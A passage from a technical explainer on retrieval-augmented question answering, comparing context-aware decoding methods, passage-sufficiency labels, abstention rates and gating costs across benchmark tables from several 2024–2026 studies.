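| An irrelevant or incomplete passage | Search again; failing that, answer from stored knowledge or decline |
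| No passage | Leave the method off; search, let the model reason, or decline |

When a request comes without a passage, searching for one is often the best remedy, since good passages raised Llama's MMLU score by about 6 points. When the search finds nothing useful, the model should answer only if it is confident enough for the task.

### Whether the passage is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having *sufficient context* if and only if some plausible answer to it follows from the information in the passage. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

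A system can apply this definition before it responds, because doing so doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question–passage pairs. However, a passage can be sufficient without being true, as with the one that names *Topaz*.

The table shows how five models did on those 115 pairs, 63 of them sufficient and 52 insufficient. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, refusals and wrong answers, in that order.

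| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

For the errors in the first column, the passage already contained the information the model needed, so better search would not have prevented them, but a context-dependent method might. In the second column, the information was missing, and strengthening the passage's influence on the answer cannot supply it. Every model gave a wrong answer at least 15% of the time in that column. The order of the models means little, because they date from 2024 and one question is worth nearly two percentage points.

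A system that declines to answer whenever the passage is insufficient would lose many right answers. On three larger tests, the stronger models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model had already learned the answer or needed the passage for only one step.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A logistic regression predicts the risk of error from these two inputs, and the system declines to answer when the risk is above a chosen threshold. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles, adding the label to confidence raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10 points at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, adding the label did not improve Gemma's results.

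Training a model to say "I don't know" worked less well. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 53.6% of questions with passages from MuSiQue and got 26.8% wrong. The researchers trained it on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the passage was insufficient. After training, it declined only 38.8% and got 36.2% wrong. Most of the examples still had an answer, so the training seems mainly to have taught the model to give one.

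### The trade-off between following and ignoring a passage

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) tested seven techniques on up to nine models with three kinds of passage. *Gold* passages contain the right answer, *conflicting* passages support a different answer, and *irrelevant* passages should not affect the response. With a gold or conflicting passage, a response scores 1 if it matches the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it scores 1 if it matches the model's answer without a passage.

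The table gives the average scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Natural Questions.

| Technique | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Improved prompt | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
| Multi-agent | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| "Memory" heads removed | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| "Context" heads removed | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
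| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

No technique improved scores with all three types of passage (gold, irrelevant and conflicting). The multi-agent technique first has the model judge whether the passage is relevant and, if it isn't, answer without it. This raised the score by 42 points with irrelevant passages but lowered it by 10 points with gold passages and 13 with conflicting ones.

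The trade-off is larger on CounterFact, where each passage is one sentence stating a fact. For the base version of the same model, removing the attention heads that favour stored knowledge raised the conflicting score from 36.0 to 96.3 and cut the irrelevant score from 79.0 to 16.7. Adaptive contrastive decoding instead lowered the conflicting score to 2.3 and raised the irrelevant score to 92.7.

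However, the irrelevant score rewards a model for keeping its first answer even if that answer was wrong. In the Natural Questions test, the multi-agent technique more than doubled this score, but accuracy on the same questions fell from 47.1% to 40.9%. Adaptive contrastive decoding raised accuracy slightly, to 49.3%. One reason for the drop with the multi-agent technique is that some of the "irrelevant" passages were useful. They came from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage, and on 14% of them at least five of the nine models switched to the right answer. A filter that removes every doubtful passage will therefore remove some useful ones too.

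### How gating works

*Gating* means switching a method on or off, or scaling its strength, according to the input. COIECD (short for contextual information-entropy constraint decoding) does this token by token. Write $\ell_c$ for a token's log probability with the passage and $\ell_q$ for its log probability without. COIECD sets a limit from the entropy of the run with the passage, and treats a token that breaks the limit as a sign of conflict:

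$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \begin{cases} \ell_c + a(\ell_c - \ell_q) & \text{if } y \text{ breaks the limit} \\ \ell_q + a(\ell_c - \ell_q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *a* = 1, the second line reduces to $\ell_c$, so tokens within the limit get their ordinary score and only the others get the CAD score. With *a* = 2, the second line becomes $2\ell_c - \ell_q$, which is CAD at strength 1, so the contrast applies to every token.

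That arithmetic helps explain COIECD's results in *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on six models. At strength 2, it gained 7.7 points on passages that contradict the model's knowledge and lost 1.9 on ordinary ones, almost the same as CAD. At strength 1, it gained 1.9 points on contradicting passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones. The gate worked at the lower strength, but the benefit was small.

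No-Worse CAD, another method tested, had almost no effect on results, good or bad. It uses CAD's scores only when the model is unsure both with and without the passage, or when its confident answer without the passage is far from an unsure one with it. In a check with Qwen3 8B, this happened on at most 0.5% of steps on any test.

Adaptive contrastive decoding scales the passage's influence instead:

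$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \mathrm{logit}(y \mid q) + w\,[\mathrm{logit}(y \mid c, q) - \mathrm{logit}(y \mid q)]$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the entropies of the two runs, so a passage counts for more when it makes the model more certain. At *w* = 1 this is ordinary decoding with the passage, and at *w* = 0 the passage has no influence. In CAD's formula, *a* equals *w* − 1, which is never positive, so the method can only weaken a passage's influence relative to ordinary decoding. In the invented World Cup example, "Two" led the document's answer, "Three", by 0.5 logits with the document in the prompt. A weight of 0.6 would widen that lead to 1.3.

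This makes it a safeguard against bad passages. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, tested it on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages and of known and unknown answers. It answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, against 50.0% for ordinary decoding and 48.3% for CAD. But the mix exaggerates the benefit. The researchers kept only relevant passages that reliably led the model to the answer and irrelevant ones that never did, so ordinary decoding was bound to score about 50%.

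Their own method adds a third run with an instruction to decline if unsure, and gives that run more weight when the other two are uncertain. Compared with adaptive contrastive decoding, it cut wrong answers from 37.5% to 32.5% but also right answers from 62.4% to 52.3%, losing about two right answers for each wrong one avoided. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, this trade raises the score only at a confidence threshold above about two thirds, a threshold that might suit medical advice but not a trivia app.

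Without a passage, both formulas return the model's ordinary scores, as CAD's does. Switching these methods off for closed-book requests therefore saves computation without changing any answers, whereas switching off Delta can change them.

### Two methods from late 2026

On ordinary passages, CAD can make a right answer wrong because subtracting the run without the passage penalises answers the model would have given anyway, including right ones. One passage in the *Accept or Repair* tests describes the University of Connecticut as holding the two longest winning streaks in college basketball, the longest being 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the women's team had won, Qwen3 8B answered 111 without CAD and "two" with it. Over the ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.7% for sampling a second answer.

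*Accept or Repair* avoids most of this damage by checking the answer first:

1. The model samples an answer in the ordinary way. If the answer's words occur together in the passage, the system keeps it.
2. If not, the model also answers the question without the passage, to show what it remembers.
3. The system then generates up to two replacements, the first with CAD and the second by contrasting the prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage. It returns the first replacement that occurs in the passage.
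4. If neither does, it falls back on a replacement that differs from the remembered answer, or on the original answer if there is none.

(The procedure for multiple-choice questions is similar, but uses the option's text in place of the answer.) On ordinary passages, this turned only 4 of 24,639 right answers into wrong ones.

In concurrent work, Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, described *factorized contrastive decoding*, which changes what the weakened run lacks. CAD's weakened prompt drops both the passage and the instruction to use it. The new method uses two weakened runs. One reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the other swaps in a passage from a different question. With $\ell$ for the normal run and $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ for the runs with the changed instruction and the changed passage, the score is

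$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \ell + 1.0\,(\ell - \ell_D) + 0.5\,(\ell - \ell_E)$$

The method uses two strengths because the instruction matters mainly when the passage contradicts the model. With the original versions of the contradicting passages, the median effect of reversing the instruction was 59% lower, while the effect of swapping the passage was 31% lower. The method can therefore give the instruction more weight without changing many answers that were already right.

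The two papers use the same test questions and baseline runs, so their scores are directly comparable. They also share a lead author, and nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the tests. The scores below combine F1 and multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. "Altered" passages contradict what the model is likely to have learned, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage. The last column gives the number of tokens processed relative to plain sampling.

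| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Stricter prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Accept or Repair does best on both kinds of passage. Part of its lead on ordinary passages comes from wording, because F1 is higher for answers that use the passage's own words, and the procedure selects such answers. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, the gain over plain sampling on ordinary passages shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3.

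### Unhelpful and absent passages

Neither paper tests the methods without a passage, and the evidence on unhelpful passages is limited. In one test, Lee and colleagues put the right passage among four from other questions, so the prompt still contained the answer. Accept or Repair raised the score from 53.8 to 61.2 with altered passages and from 72.7 to 75.5 with ordinary ones.

If no passage contains the answer, the procedure could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, a model might correctly answer from memory that the song comes from *Mahogany* when the only passage is the entry on Turkish currency. Because "Mahogany" does not occur in the passage, the system rejects it and requests replacements. It then rejects any replacement that matches the answer from memory, so "Mahogany" is ruled out again. If either contrast produces a different film, the system returns that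 film. The same would happen with an empty passage. This is inferred from the published steps, not shown by an experiment, but it is a good reason to check that a passage is present and sufficient before using the method.

Factorized contrastive decoding has one result on passages that lack the answer. The prompt told the model to reply "unknown" for these passages, and the method raised the share of such replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. All six models improved, with Llama 3.1 8B gaining the most (from 43.1% to 54.8%). The weakened run with the reversed instruction also omitted the sentence about replying "unknown", so the contrast amplified that sentence's effect. Delta may have gained on SQuAD v2's unanswerable questions in a similar way.

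Even so, the models gave some other answer half the time. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the method makes a model say "unknown" when the passage *does* contain the answer, so part of the improvement could come from a general tendency to decline to answer. They leave irrelevant passages for future work.

### A worked deployment

Delta's published results are enough for a rough calculation of what gating is worth. Suppose 60% of a service's requests come with a document and gain 3.00 points, as on SQuAD v1.1 with greedy decoding, and the other 40% lose 0.29 points, as on MMLU. With Delta always on, the average change is

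$$0.6 \times 3.00 - 0.4 \times 0.29 \approx 1.68$$

With Delta on only for document requests, the average gain is 0.6 × 3.00 = 1.80 points, about 0.12 more than with Delta always on. The larger benefit of gating is that it reduces computation. Delta needs a second run of the model for each request it handles, so 100 requests need 100 extra runs if it is always on and 60 if it is gated. Gating therefore cuts the extra runs by 40% and total runs by 20%.

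If a share *s* of requests has documents, leaving Delta on all the time breaks even when 3.00*s* = 0.29(1 − *s*), or *s* = 0.29/3.29, about 9%. A service with a smaller share of document requests would do better without Delta than with it always on.

These averages mix two measures. The 3.00 is a gain in exact match, some of which probably comes from trimming extra words, while the 0.29 is a loss in multiple-choice accuracy, so an average of 1.68 doesn't mean 1.68 more correct answers per hundred requests. The 0.29 loss may also be due to chance. If the true loss is zero, gating doesn't improve any answers, though it still saves computation.

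The result depends far more on the documents than on the gate. On the answerable half of SQuAD v2, where the prompt allowed the model to decline, Delta lowered the score by 1.6 points. If a service's document requests resembled those questions, the average change would be about −1.1 points with Delta always on and −1.0 with gating. A service should therefore measure Delta's gain on its own documents before deciding how to gate it.

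### Reporting the two settings separately

A developer who tests a context-dependent method should report open-book and closed-book results separately, ideally for the same questions. A combined average depends on the mix of tests, as the deployment example shows, and a gain in one setting can hide a loss in the other. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks make this easy because FACTS Parametric tests recall without sources, while FACTS Grounding tests whether an answer is supported by a supplied document.

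Accuracy alone is not enough in either setting. Joren and colleagues counted right answers, refusals and wrong answers for two small models, with and without passages. Each cell gives the percentages in that order.

| Model and test | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8 / 76.4 / 20.8 | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 / 57.0 / 24.2 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 |
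| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6 / 29.8 / 63.6 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 / 7.6 / 60.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |

On MuSiQue, passages gave Llama seven times as many right answers, but they also made it decline less often, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 26.8% of all questions. As a share of the questions it answered, wrong answers fell from 88% to 58%. Whether passages increased or reduced hallucination depends on the denominator, so a report should give the number of right, wrong and declined answers.

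It would also help to report open-book results separately for sufficient and insufficient passages, and to include some passages that contradict the model. If all passages are pooled, CAD's gain of 7.8 points on altered passages and loss of 2.1 on ordinary ones average out to a modest gain that matches neither result. A closed-book test needs the prompt format that the service will use. If the software leaves an empty "Passage:" heading and an instruction to use the passage when there is no document, even CAD's two runs may differ, in which case its closed-book effect will no longer be exactly zero.
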